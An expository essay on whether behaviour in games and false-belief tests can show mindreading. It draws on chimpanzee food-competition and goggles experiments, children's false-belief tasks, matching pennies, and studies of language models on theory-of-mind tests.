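# Evidence for mindreading in AI: what behaviour in games can and cannot show

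## Mindreading, behaviour-reading and what a game measures

Mindreading is attributing mental states, such as seeing, knowing or believing, to another agent and using those attributions to predict or influence what the agent does. Psychologists also call it theory of mind or mentalising. For decades they looked for it in apes, birds and young children. More recently, researchers have begun to look for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by having them play games against an opponent. A model that keeps winning at hide-and-seek may know what its opponent is thinking, but whether the wins are evidence of that depends on what else could have produced them.

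Mindreading comes in grades. The least demanding is attributing perception, such as working out whether a rival can see a piece of food. Next is attributing knowledge and ignorance, such as recognising that a rival who didn't see the food being hidden doesn't know where it is. Attributing false belief is harder, because it means recognising that the rival thinks the food is in the box when it isn't. Higher still are beliefs about beliefs, including the kind that matters most in a contest, what my opponent believes about me. An animal can have one grade without the next. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested chimpanzees and six-year-old children in the same competitive set-up and found that the children understood both ignorance and false belief, while the chimpanzees understood only ignorance. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research and concluded that chimpanzees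 grasp what others want, see and know, but that there was no evidence yet that they grasp false beliefs. The conclusion about false beliefs is now less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes eye-tracking experiments from 2016 in which apes tended to look where a mistaken person would search, though several of the infant studies behind that method have since failed to replicate.

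The standing rival to mindreading is behaviour-reading, which means predicting what an agent will do from observable cues and regularities, without representing its mental states. Roche's *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection* gives the example of a child who correctly predicts that her dog will run after a bone across the yard. She may have noticed that the dog's eyes were open and that nothing stood between it and the bone, judged that the dog saw the bone, and relied on her belief that the dog chases bones it sees. Or she may have noticed the same cues and relied on her belief that the dog chases bones when its eyes are open and nothing is in the way. The evidence and the prediction are the same in both cases, but only in the first does the child represent what the dog sees. Philosophers call the difficulty of distinguishing such explanations by experiment the logical problem.

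Metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge or ability and using the result to decide what to do, as a student does when she skips an exam question because she expects to get it wrong. As with mindreading, there is a rival explanation for the behaviour, since she might skip every long question simply because long questions tend to be hard. Researchers disagree about whether metacognition and mindreading are one capacity. Roche notes that many philosophers and psychologists assign them to separate mechanisms, while the philosopher Peter Carruthers treats introspection as, roughly, mindreading applied to oneself. Because this dispute is open, evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

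### The chimpanzee question

The experimental work goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to make predictions. Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tasks. She watched thirty-second videos of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were too high, too far outside the bars, or behind a box. The trainer froze the last five seconds, handed her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the man had to take cement blocks off a box before he could move it.

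Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed to the man a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it, but they also considered other explanations. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the video, but every object appeared in every scene, so matching could not pick out the right answer. She might also have put herself in the man's place and chosen what she would do. To test that, they filmed the problems again with two actors: Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith, but only twice out of eight for Bill. The other times, she picked a bad outcome, such as Bill falling over the box. This counts against simple empathy, but it also makes it unclear whether she was choosing what the man would do in the first experiment or what she wanted to happen to him.

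According to the third alternative, association, Sarah had met similar situations in daily life and picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. Premack and Woodruff admitted that the banana videos could not rule this out. "No single experiment can be all things to all objections," they wrote, but they hoped the right combination of experiments could answer the objections.

Three philosophers, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, replied in the same journal, and their replies shaped much of what followed. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) asked why Sarah could not have reached her predictions by "purely behavioural computations". Bennett thought the best answer would be that predicting without attributing beliefs is far more complicated than predicting by attributing them, but it was not clear that this held for the banana videos.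 He proposed letting Sarah see someone turn the key, or sneak the box away, behind the man's back. In Dennett's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, an experimenter leaves the key to a banana locker in box A, and a second person moves it to box B while the experimenter is away. A chimpanzee that attributes beliefs should expect the experimenter to go back to box A, even though the chimpanzee knows the key is in B.

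### Why a false belief tells more than a true one

Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, illustrate the reasoning behind these proposals with an example. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in the basket and sees B searching for food. A can predict that B will look in the basket just from knowing where the chocolate is, without thinking about B's mind. When B's belief about the location is true, a correct prediction can't show whether A relied on that belief or on the location itself, because both lead to the same answer. If B's belief is false, a prediction based only on the actual location will be wrong.

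Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into a test for children in 1983. In the familiar version, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the child is asked where Maxi will look for it. Wimmer and Perner told each child two such stories and counted those who pointed to the original place in both. According to their abstract, reproduced in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, no child aged 3 to 4 did so, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children move from below chance to above chance over the preschool years. Scoring below chance means that the younger children reliably name the drawer, where the chocolate really is,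 rather than guessing.

We learn rather little from a child's failure on this test. The child has to follow a story, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Maxi *will* look, not where he should. Psychologists call such extra requirements auxiliary demands. Bloom and German point out that three-year-olds also fail a similar task about an outdated photograph, which involves no beliefs. They thought success was much more informative than failure, and said it would be big news if a chimpanzee passed.

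Passing a false-belief test can also have other explanations. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) reports work from Arizona State University that used three possible locations instead of two. With two boxes, a child who grasps only that Maxi missed the move, and so will get it wrong, has just one wrong box to point to, and pointing to it is the correct answer. With a third box, there are two wrong boxes, and Maxi has a reason to look in only one of them. Children did not reliably pass this version until they were 6 or 7. The two-box test had ruled out the explanation that children simply report where the chocolate is, but not the explanation that they understand ignorance without understanding false belief.

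### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In a game, the player makes a choice that gains or loses points, instead of answering a question as the child does. The payoff is the number of points a player receives for each combination of choices. In matching pennies, the simplest game that rewards prediction, two players choose left or right at the same moment. One player, the matcher, gains a point if the choices agree and loses a point if they differ, and the other player's payoffs are the reverse. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, gave language models this game as hide-and-seek, with the seeker as matcher.

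Let *q* be the probability that the opponent plays left. The matcher's average payoff is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, from playing left and 1 − 2*q* from playing right. A player's best response is the choice that earns the most given what the other player is expected to do. For the matcher, that is left when *q* is above one half and right when it is below. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium in matching pennies, because the losing player would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose left or right at random with equal probability, and each has an average payoff of zero.

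A player can carry out that strategy by flipping a coin. It earns zero on average against any opponent, so breaking even with a very clever opponent doesn't show that a player has insight into that opponent. To earn more than zero in the long run, a player needs an opponent that departs from fifty-fifty and some way to exploit this.

In other games the best response depends on how far ahead the others are thinking. Suppose many people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. People who pick without thinking about the others will average about 50. Someone who expects that should pick two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3, and someone who expects everybody else to pick 33.3 should pick 22.2. After *k* steps of this reasoning the number is 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which shrinks towards 0. This is called level-k reasoning, in which a level-k player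 best responds to players one level below. Zero is the equilibrium, because if everyone picks it, nobody can do better by changing. But zero is a poor choice if the others average 33, because the winning number is then 22.

A player who picks 22 may have reasoned about what everyone else was thinking, or may just remember that 22 won last time or have read that it usually does well. We can't tell which from the number alone, and the same is true when language models play the game.

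### Two players with the same score

In the earlier game of matching pennies, the opponent wants to mismatch and plays left 70% of the time. One player counts the frequency of the opponent's choices, sees that left is ahead, and plays left. Another tracks beliefs, meaning that it keeps updating its estimate of what the opponent believes. It reasons that an opponent who wants to mismatch and leans left must expect it to play right, so it plays left too. After the first few rounds, both players choose left every time. Each wins 70% of rounds and loses 30%, an average of 0.4 points a round, or 20 points over fifty rounds.

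A third player can make the same choice without representing the opponent at all. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language models with several such learners, the simplest of which only learns which of its own actions has been rewarded. Against this opponent, the average payoff is 0.4 for left and −0.4 for right, so that learner also settles on left.

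The score also doesn't measure how accurate a forecast is. The belief tracker would make the same move whether it put the chance of left at 55%, 70% or 95%. Xie and colleagues stress that in their own hide-and-seek game, every forecast on the same side of 50% gives the same best response, so a player's earnings can improve while its estimate of the opponent stays inaccurate.

The two players would act differently if the opponent's beliefs visibly changed before its behaviour did. Suppose the opponent has been playing without seeing the other side's moves, and after round 50 someone shows it the full record of those moves while the player watches. The record is nearly all left, so the opponent now has good reason to expect left, and from then on it plays *right* 70% of the time. The belief tracker anticipates this and switches to right in round 51. The frequency counter has tallied about 35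 lefts and 15 rights, so it keeps playing left, and on average its tally does not even out until round 100. Over those second fifty rounds, the belief tracker gains about 20 points and the frequency counter loses about 20, which is all it had won in the first fifty.

It matters that the player saw the opponent get the record. If the opponent had drifted from left to right for no visible reason, the belief tracker would have had only the moves to learn from, and a counter that used only the last ten rounds might well have adapted faster. The test would then have measured speed of learning. Xie and colleagues call for future tasks like this, with simple cues matched across opponents and a point where belief-based and reactive strategies lead to different actions.

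Even the switch in round 51 would not settle whether the player is mindreading. A player that changes sides after any interruption would also switch, so the opponent should sometimes get a blank sheet instead of the record, in which case the right move is to stay with left. A player that has watched earlier opponents change sides after seeing a record could have learned that pattern, so the first such encounter is stronger evidence than the tenth. And because a random choice between two moves is right half the time, one correct switch is weak evidence. Each of these controls rules out a particular rival explanation but leaves others. When someone reports that a chimpanzee, a child or a language model has played as a mindreader would, we should ask which rival explanation the result excludes.

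## The sceptical view that success shows only behaviour-reading

Sceptics about animal mindreading accept that chimpanzees predict one another well, but argue that behaviour-reading alone could explain this and that the usual experiments can't show otherwise. The argument took its present form in reply to experiments in which two chimpanzees competed for fruit.

### The food-competition experiments

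In the 1990s most of the experimental evidence on mindreading in chimpanzees was negative. Chimpanzees begged as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suspected that the task was the problem, since chimpanzees normally compete with groupmates for food and rarely meet anyone who wants to help them find it. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (conspecifics are members of the same species), Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room. One piece of food lay in the open and another behind a barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Dominants took nearly everything they could see and reach. Subordinates got a small head start, so they had to choose before the dominant came in, and they went much more often for the piece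 that only they could see.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, moved the question from what the dominant can see now to what she saw a moment ago. They used three cages in a row, with the subordinate at one end, the dominant at the other and two cloth bags standing in the middle cage as screens. An experimenter with a pincer on a long pole placed one piece of apple or banana on the subordinate's side of one bag. The subordinate always watched this through the gap under her door. The dominant's view varied:

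- In the uninformed condition, the dominant's door stayed shut while the experimenter placed the fruit. In the matching control, it stood ajar and she could watch.
- In the misinformed condition, the dominant watched the fruit go behind one bag. Then her door closed and the experimenter moved the fruit behind the other. In the matching control, she watched the move as well.

In all four conditions, the subordinate saw the same scene when she chose, with a piece of fruit on her side of a bag and a closed door across the room. The dominant's door opened only once the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage, or after 30 seconds if she stayed put. She therefore had no behaviour to read when she chose. Each session also included two trials with the fruit in the open and both animals released together, so that subordinates couldn't count on the head start.

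Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with 16 test trials each. They got more of the fruit when the dominant had not seen where it was, in both the uninformed and the misinformed comparisons (p < 0.01 for each). The test statistics imply that, in each comparison, eight of the nine animals did better when the dominant lacked the information and the ninth did equally well either way. Their success did not change detectably over the four sessions, which counts against their having learned a trick during the experiment.

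In a second experiment, a dominant watched the fruit being hidden, and during a 90-second delay the experimenters either left her in place or swapped her for another dominant who had not seen it hidden. Seven of eight subordinates got more fruit against the newcomer, and the eighth showed no difference. In a third experiment, the experimenters hid two pieces of fruit. The dominant had seen only one of them hidden or moved to its final place, but the subordinates showed no reliable preference between the two. Hare and colleagues blamed the design, because many dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag she approached, on 34% of trials overall, so what they had seen made little difference to what they did. They also thought that keeping track of two items may have been too much for the subordinates.

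Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what particular groupmates have and have not seen in the immediate past, but did not claim that chimpanzees have a human-like theory of mind. They suggested that perhaps the subordinate "rewinds the tape" and acts as if her competitor were watching the food being hidden now.

The amount of fruit a subordinate gets depends partly on what the dominant does. A dominant who saw the hiding can run straight to the right bag, while a misinformed one may run to the wrong bag, so the subordinate could get more in the second case without understanding anything. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) raises the possibility that the results reflect what the dominants knew and not what the subordinates thought they knew. A cleaner measure is whether the subordinate left her cage at all, because the dominant was still shut in at that point. On this measure,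 subordinates held back more often when the dominant had watched the hiding than when she was uninformed (p < 0.05). In the misinformed comparison, only four animals behaved differently between conditions. All four differed in the predicted direction, but the test can't reach the usual significance threshold with so few animals (p = 0.063).

The weakness matters because Hare and colleagues needed the misinformed comparison to rule out a simpler explanation. A dominant who stares at the fruit while someone hides it may simply frighten the subordinate. This fear alone would explain the uninformed result, but not the misinformed result, because there the subordinate saw the dominant watching in both conditions.

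Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also had trouble replicating the finding. Their 2002 paper, *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, reports eight experiments with seven chimpanzees, modelled on the 2000 study. Subordinates again got more hidden than visible food, but that would happen anyway if the dominant took the visible piece and left. The informative measure is which piece the subordinate goes for first, and the experiments consistently failed to show a preference for the hidden one. Even the animals that tended to go for the hidden piece first did so whether or not the barrier blocked the rival's view. Later work supported the original finding, and *Vicarious representation*, a more recent theoretical paper on social cognition, treats it as successfully replicated with sufficient controls. The sceptics' main argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because in making it they accept the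 results.

### A rule for every result

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, grant that chimpanzees are quite intelligent. A chimpanzee can form a concept of a threat display, rather than storing every instance of pursed lips and bristling hair separately. It can then predict what usually follows a threat display and adjust its own behaviour. They call this the behavioural abstraction hypothesis. Unlike the old behaviourism, it allows for representations in the animal's head. On their view, both sides of the debate agree that chimpanzees have such representations and disagree only about whether some of them represent mental states as well as behaviour.

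They then apply one rule to the conditions. The dominant will probably go after the fruit if she was present and facing it when it arrived where it is now, and probably won't otherwise. This rule covers the uninformed and misinformed conditions, as well as the swap, in which Joe was present and facing the fruit and Mary was not. A mindreading subordinate would start from the same observations and add "so the dominant knows where it is", which makes no difference to what the subordinate does.

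The rule needs careful wording. *The Behaviour Reading Demon*, a set of lecture slides on the problem, uses a simpler version from Penn and Povinelli (2007), in which the subordinate leaves food alone if a dominant who is present has oriented towards it. Read literally, this gets the misinformed condition wrong, because the dominant oriented towards the fruit before it was moved. Povinelli and Vonk's version avoids this error by specifying "where it is now", but its claim that dominants who had not seen the final hiding place "probably won't" go is wrong. They still approached the bags on 89% of trials, against about 92% for those who had seen it. The rule would have to concern where dominants go, or how directly, and subordinates would have to have learned it mostly before the experiment. A sceptic can accept both amendments, but each makes the rule look more fitted to the data.

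Povinelli and Vonk also argue that success in natural tasks is the weakest evidence of mindreading, because evolution or experience is most likely to have supplied a behavioural rule for situations an animal faces every day. Their objection applies to competition over food, which Hare and colleagues had chosen because chimpanzees face it daily. Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls won't help as long as the animal can recognise the relevant behaviour: "Control will chase control with no end in sight". They propose a version of the goggles test instead, in which the animal has only its own experience to go on.

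Sceptics also offer an explanation for why the mindreading interpretation feels so obvious. If humans and chimpanzees inherited the same system for abstracting from behaviour, and only the human line later added a system for reinterpreting behaviour in terms of mental states, the two species would still do many of the same things, but humans would see minds at work behind all of them.

### Lurz's recipe

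The philosopher Robert Lurz made the reply into a general procedure, which Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, quotes from Lurz's 2011 book. It takes three steps:

1. State the mindreading hypothesis. Animal A expects B to do *r* because A thinks that B is in mental state *m*, and *m* is likely to lead to *r*.
2. List the observable facts *s*, about B's behaviour or surroundings, from which A could have told that B was in *m*.
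3. Replace *m* with *s*. Now A expects B to do *r* because A has observed *s*.

For the chimpanzees, *m* is the dominant's knowledge that the fruit is behind the left-hand bag, and *r* is her going there. The subordinate's grounds *s* are that the dominant was looking under her door when the fruit arrived at that bag. Replacing *m* with *s* gives the rule that dominants who were looking when the fruit arrived at a place go to that place. The subordinate can act on this rule in every condition of the 2001 experiments without any concept of knowledge.

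The same recipe works on an AI system playing a repeated game. Suppose a language model is the matcher in matching pennies and has played left five times in a row against an opponent who has seen each move and wants to mismatch. In the sixth round the model switches to right, the opponent also plays right, and the model wins. One might say that the model reasoned, "it believes I will go left, so it will go right". The observable basis for attributing that belief is the run of five lefts. Without the belief, the reasoning becomes "after histories like this, players go right", which leads to the same move.

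Let *h* be the history of the game as the model has seen it. If the model works out the opponent's belief from the history, the belief it attributes is a function of the history, *b* = *f*(*h*). If it then predicts the opponent's move from that belief, the prediction is *g*(*b*), or *g*(*f*(*h*)). A second player with a rule that goes straight from *h* to that value will make the same prediction after every possible history. Showing the opponent a record of past moves, as in the earlier example, doesn't distinguish the two players, because the showing becomes part of *h*. They differ in whether anything inside them represents *b*, and that difference need not show in their moves.

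Lurz thought that some designs could avoid this problem, and proposed one with fake bananas. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that the dominant takes real, yellow bananas and ignores fake, orange ones. The subordinate also learns, with other objects, that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. In the test, a yellow banana is placed behind a red screen. A mindreader should expect the dominant to see the banana as orange and leave it alone. According to Lurz, a behaviour-reader should notice only that the dominant has a clear line of gaze to a yellow banana, and expect the dominant to take it. Buckner replies that Lurz did not apply his own recipe fully. The colour of the screen is also observable, so the behaviour-reader can use the rule that yellow things behind red screens have the same consequences as orange things in plain view, and it then makes the same prediction as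 the mindreader.

Even a prediction based partly on private evidence may not require mindreading. Suppose I expect my student to say that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are unequal, partly because they look unequal to me. As Roche points out, I could go directly from "they look unequal to me, and my student is facing them with open eyes" to "my student will say they are unequal", without attributing any experience to the student.

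The recipe shows that a behaviour-reading twin can always be written down, but Lurz requires the twin to be at least as plausible as the original, and the recipe doesn't show that it is. The recipe also applies far beyond mindreading. We recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure, and by the same three steps one could argue that nobody has a concept of a cow, only of that bundle of cues. Buckner uses the comparison to argue that the dispute is really about what makes a representation be about one thing and not another. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that the logical problem is a version of a general sceptical puzzle about every theory that mentions unobservable things, so psychologists don't have to solve it before they can have evidence. I think that is right about the logical point, but a sceptic can still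 argue in a particular case that the animal, or the model, very likely learned the behaviour-reading rule.

### Heyes's complaint about the alternatives

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes also doubts that the food-competition experiments show mindreading, but she thinks "behaviour-reading" is a bad name for the opposing view. In 1998 she urged researchers to look for rival explanations across the whole of psychology. By her account, they instead began to accept as a rival any rule about people, objects and places that someone could state in everyday terms. Such rules are so easy to invent that no experiment can exclude them all. Meanwhile, researchers overlook well-established processes of attention, memory and learning that could produce the same behaviour, which Heyes calls submentalising.

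Her best example comes from human adults. In an experiment by Samson and colleagues (2010), people counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room in which a human figure stood facing one wall. They were slower and made more mistakes when the figure could see fewer dots than they could, as if they couldn't help registering its point of view. Santiesteban and colleagues (2013) replaced the figure with an arrow, and the effect was just as strong, although an arrow can't see. Apparently the direction the figure faced was enough to draw people's attention to some of the dots.

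Heyes wants the same kind of control for animals. In an experiment by Bugnyar (2011), ravens choosing between two hidden stores of cheese tended to go first to the one that the rival now in front of them had watched being made. The sight of that rival may merely have reminded them of the place associated with it. To test this, Heyes would replace the rivals with lifeless patterns that are equally easy to tell apart, and run both versions on pigeons as well as ravens. If pigeons do as well with patterns as ravens do with rivals, the task doesn't require mindreading. If the effect appears only with living rivals, or only in species adapted to a complicated social life, the mindreading explanation gains support. The equivalent controls for a game-playing model would be to present the same sequence of lefts and rights as the output of a machine with a fixed schedule, and to have a simple frequency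 counter play the same game.

She also recommends training an animal on one set of cues, testing it on another, and looking closely at the first few trials. Povinelli and colleagues (1990) trained chimpanzees to trust a person who had been in the room while someone hid food over a person who had come in afterwards. In the transfer test, both people were in the room, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees chose the advice of the person without the bag more often. Later analysis found that they were at chance on the first five trials, so they had probably learned to use the bag as a cue during the test. Averaging a language model's results over a whole match can likewise hide the fact that it learned during the match.

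### The argument returns for language models

When language models became good at stories, researchers gave them the false-belief tests written for children, and the old argument started again. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review the main results in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief tasks taken from earlier research, but those tasks had probably been in its training data, so it might have remembered the answers. Kosinski (2024) used forty new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

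A model that can't recite an answer word for word because the story is new may still recognise the type of story. Ullman (2023) tested for this by making small changes to standard tasks. In one task, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the right answer is that the person thinks it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an earlier model than GPT-4, passed many of the original tasks but failed the altered ones, still attributing a false belief. A player following the rule "when the label and the contents differ, answer with the label" would make the same mistake. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira et al., 2023) reported a wider set of stress tests on several models and similarly concluded that they had some ability but relied on shallow shortcuts, which adversarial examples exposed.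 Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people watching.

These failures are weaker evidence against mindreading than they look. Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many of the errors on Ullman's altered stories to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world. A model that has learned only from text may not work out that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. When the researchers spelled out such implications, many of the errors disappeared. The altered story had added what researchers who study children call an auxiliary demand. GPT-3.5 also dates from 2022, so its mistakes do not show what the models of late 2026 can do.

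A newer model's success with the transparent bag would not alone refute the sceptic. The model could still be following the same rule with one more clause, "unless the person can see inside". Ullman's altered stories have also been public since 2023, so later models could have trained on them.

The sceptic has a better case against a language model than against an ape, because it is easier to explain how the model could have learned the behavioural rule. With animals, this is usually the weak point of a behaviour-reading explanation. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, complain that there is rarely any concrete evidence that the animals had the experiences they would have needed. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text by and about people attributing beliefs to one another, including detective stories, advice on bluffing at poker, textbook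 treatments of matching pennies, and the psychology papers that contain the tests. The model can learn from this text which actions follow which situations, without repeating the writers' reasoning about beliefs. The training data may even contain a rule such as "after histories like this, players go right" in more or less those words.

Success on the first trial, which is good evidence that a chimpanzee did not learn a rule during the experiment, is therefore weaker evidence for a language model. It does not help much if the model explains its move by saying that the opponent expected left, since people write that kind of explanation too. This does not show that the model is using a list of rules. Keller and Eisenmann argue that it is a mistake to infer from the simple training objective, predicting the next piece of text, that a model can only memorise patterns. Attributing beliefs might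 be an efficient way to predict what people in a story will do next, and if so, training could produce it. But the behaviour-reading twin is a realistic possibility for a language model, whereas for an ape it can seem contrived.

### One account for many tasks

The main reply to the sceptics is that they explain experiments one at a time. Call and Tomasello, in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, concede that a behavioural rule can nearly always account for a single result. But they list 16 lines of evidence about perception and knowledge and ten about goals, many of which put chimpanzees in situations that were new to them. In one experiment, a human competitor sat in a booth and chimpanzees could reach for food through a clear tunnel or an opaque one. They preferred the opaque tunnel, where the competitor couldn't see their arm, even though they couldn't see the competitor either.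 In another, the competitor's head was down, and the chimpanzees chose a silent door over a noisy one from the first trials.

A rule about which way a dominant chimpanzee was facing can't explain the result with the silent door. The sceptic needs separate rules for the door, the tunnels and the fruit that moved, whereas "chimpanzees understand what others see, hear and know" explains all three. Three of the studies on goals raise a different problem, because chimpanzees raised by humans copied what a person was trying to do rather than the person's failed movements, or copied deliberate actions more than accidental ones. Call and Tomasello argue that behavioural rules predict what somebody will do next but provide no basis for choosing what to imitate. They add that most of these experiments closely follow ones on human infants, so a consistent sceptic would have to deny that infants understand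 goals or perception.

Halina describes the logic behind this strategy. In any one experiment, researchers can't change what an agent sees without also changing something observable, such as the position of a barrier. So they change what the agent sees in many ways, with a barrier, closed eyes, a turned back or an opaque tunnel. If the chimpanzee treats all these cases alike, and they have nothing observable in common, it is responding to whether the agent can see.

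The 2001 experiments are also part of the reason Call and Tomasello stopped short of crediting chimpanzees with an understanding of false belief. A subordinate who understood that a misinformed dominant would go to the *wrong* bag should have succeeded nearly every time. On their reading of the results, subordinates did no better against misinformed dominants than against uninformed ones, so recognising the dominant's ignorance was enough to explain the subordinates' behaviour.

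A sceptic can still propose a behaviour-reading explanation for success on each task on the list, and whether one broad explanation should be preferred to many narrow ones is a separate question. For chimpanzees, though, the reply does shift the burden of proof to the sceptic, because nobody has shown where an ape would have learned about opaque tunnels and silent doors. The same reply is harder to make for language models, because tasks may differ greatly from one another and still all be familiar from human writing, which is full of people hiding, bluffing and tiptoeing past each other. To challenge the sceptic as strongly, the tasks would have to differ from what people have written about as well as from each other.

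## The experimental view that controls can exclude behaviour-reading

Povinelli and Vonk thought that one kind of experiment could distinguish a mindreader from a behaviour-reader, and many of their opponents agreed. A subject usually learns a behavioural rule by watching others behave. If experimenters put the subject in a situation in which it has never watched anyone, it can't have learned the rule that way, and a correct prediction needs another explanation. Researchers have since tried this with human infants, great apes and dogs, and have run a closely related test on ravens, with mixed results.

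### How the goggles test works

Heyes proposed the goggles test in 1998. Povinelli and Vonk's version uses buckets with visors instead of goggles, and a chimpanzee goes through three stages:

1. It puts on a red bucket and a blue one. The visors look identical from outside, but it can see out of the red bucket and not out of the blue one.
2. It never sees anyone else wear either bucket.
3. Two people put on the buckets, and it can beg for food from one of them.

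A chimpanzee that attributes seeing can work out that the person in the red bucket will see it begging, because the chimpanzee could see when it wore the red bucket itself. A behaviour-reader would need a rule about what people in red and blue buckets do, but it has never watched anyone wearing one, so it should beg at random. Swapping the colours for half of the chimpanzees ensures that a preference for red can't produce the result.

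Some later experiments compare two groups instead. One group learns first-hand that a barrier is see-through, and the other learns that an identical-looking barrier is opaque. Both groups then watch the same person do the same things with the barrier. Let *h* stand for everything a subject has observed of other agents, and *e* for what it has experienced itself. Only *e* differs between the groups. If the groups expect different things from the person, a rule that uses only *h* can't explain the difference.

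### Chimpanzees, masks and fly screens

Penn and Povinelli reported that chimpanzees failed a version with buckets. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) tried again with a design that 18-month-old infants had passed in a study by Meltzoff and Brooks (2008). In the infant study, some infants tried an ordinary blindfold and others tried a trick blindfold that the wearer can see through. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards one of two toys. The infants' tendency to follow the adult's gaze, scored from −4 to 4, averaged 1.04 after trying the trick blindfold and 0.12 after trying the ordinary one.

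Karg's team gave 25 chimpanzees eight minutes with a handheld mask made of either opaque material or fly screen. An experimenter held it between the chimpanzee's eyes and a toy or a piece of fruit, so that the animal could find out whether the object was still visible. She then held the mask to her own face and turned towards a target on the left or right. The chimpanzees looked at the target she had turned towards in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced.

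Following someone's gaze takes a chimpanzee almost no effort and may be automatic, so the second experiment gave the animals a reason to care about what the experimenter could see. Eighteen chimpanzees could steal banana from either of two boxes while the experimenter sat opposite, and she pulled the food away if she saw a hand in a box. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of fly screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen when the lids were propped open. Once the lids were down, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. The chimpanzees chose the box with the opaque lid in about 56% of trials, which was significantly above chance (p = 0.036).

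That is between 13 and 14 trials out of 24, when guessing would give 12, and only ten of the eighteen animals scored above 50%. They did no better when one lid was plainly transparent, so the whole task may have been hard for them, not just the part that required past experience. Choosing the opaque lid earned them food, so they could have learned to do it during the test, but Karg and colleagues found no improvement between the first and last trials. The preference disappeared when the experimenter left the room, but this control paired the opaque lid with the transparent one, so we don't know whether the chimpanzees would have preferred the opaque lid to the fly screen with nobody watching. I think the result is modest support for mindreading.

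### A false belief behind a barrier

*Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes eye-tracking experiments from 2016 in which Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed films to about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In one film, a man watches someone in a gorilla suit hide in one of two haystacks. The man leaves, and the gorilla moves to the other haystack and then runs away. When the man returns, he heads for the middle, giving no sign of which haystack he will try. About a quarter of the apes looked at neither haystack. Most of the other 29 looked first at the one where the man would wrongly believe the gorilla was hiding. They couldn't have been looking for the gorilla, because they had seen it leave.

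As Bugnyar points out, the apes could have got this right by following the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) set out to exclude that rule by combining the film with the goggles test. They randomly assigned 47 apes to two groups. Each ape spent about five minutes with a tall frame covered in white cloth and decorated with tinsel, while an experimenter moved food and other objects behind it. For one group the cloth was opaque. For the other it was a mesh that looked the same from a distance but that the apes could see through up close.

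The next day, after a short reminder, both groups watched the same film. The gorilla character hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. The man goes behind the white barrier, with his legs showing below it. The gorilla moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. If the barrier is opaque, he should still think the object is in the original box. If it is see-through, he knows the object is gone, so there is no reason to expect him to try either box.

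Thirty apes looked at one or both boxes during those six seconds. Kano and colleagues scored each ape by subtracting the time it spent looking at the other box from the time it spent looking at the original box, then dividing by the total. A score of 0.5 means the ape looked at the original box three times as long as at the other. The 13 apes in the opaque group favoured the original box (p = 0.019), the 17 in the see-through group favoured neither, and the two groups differed (p = 0.033). The direction of the apes' first looks, which had been the main evidence in 2016, showed no such difference. In the opaque group, seven apes looked first at the original box and six at the other.

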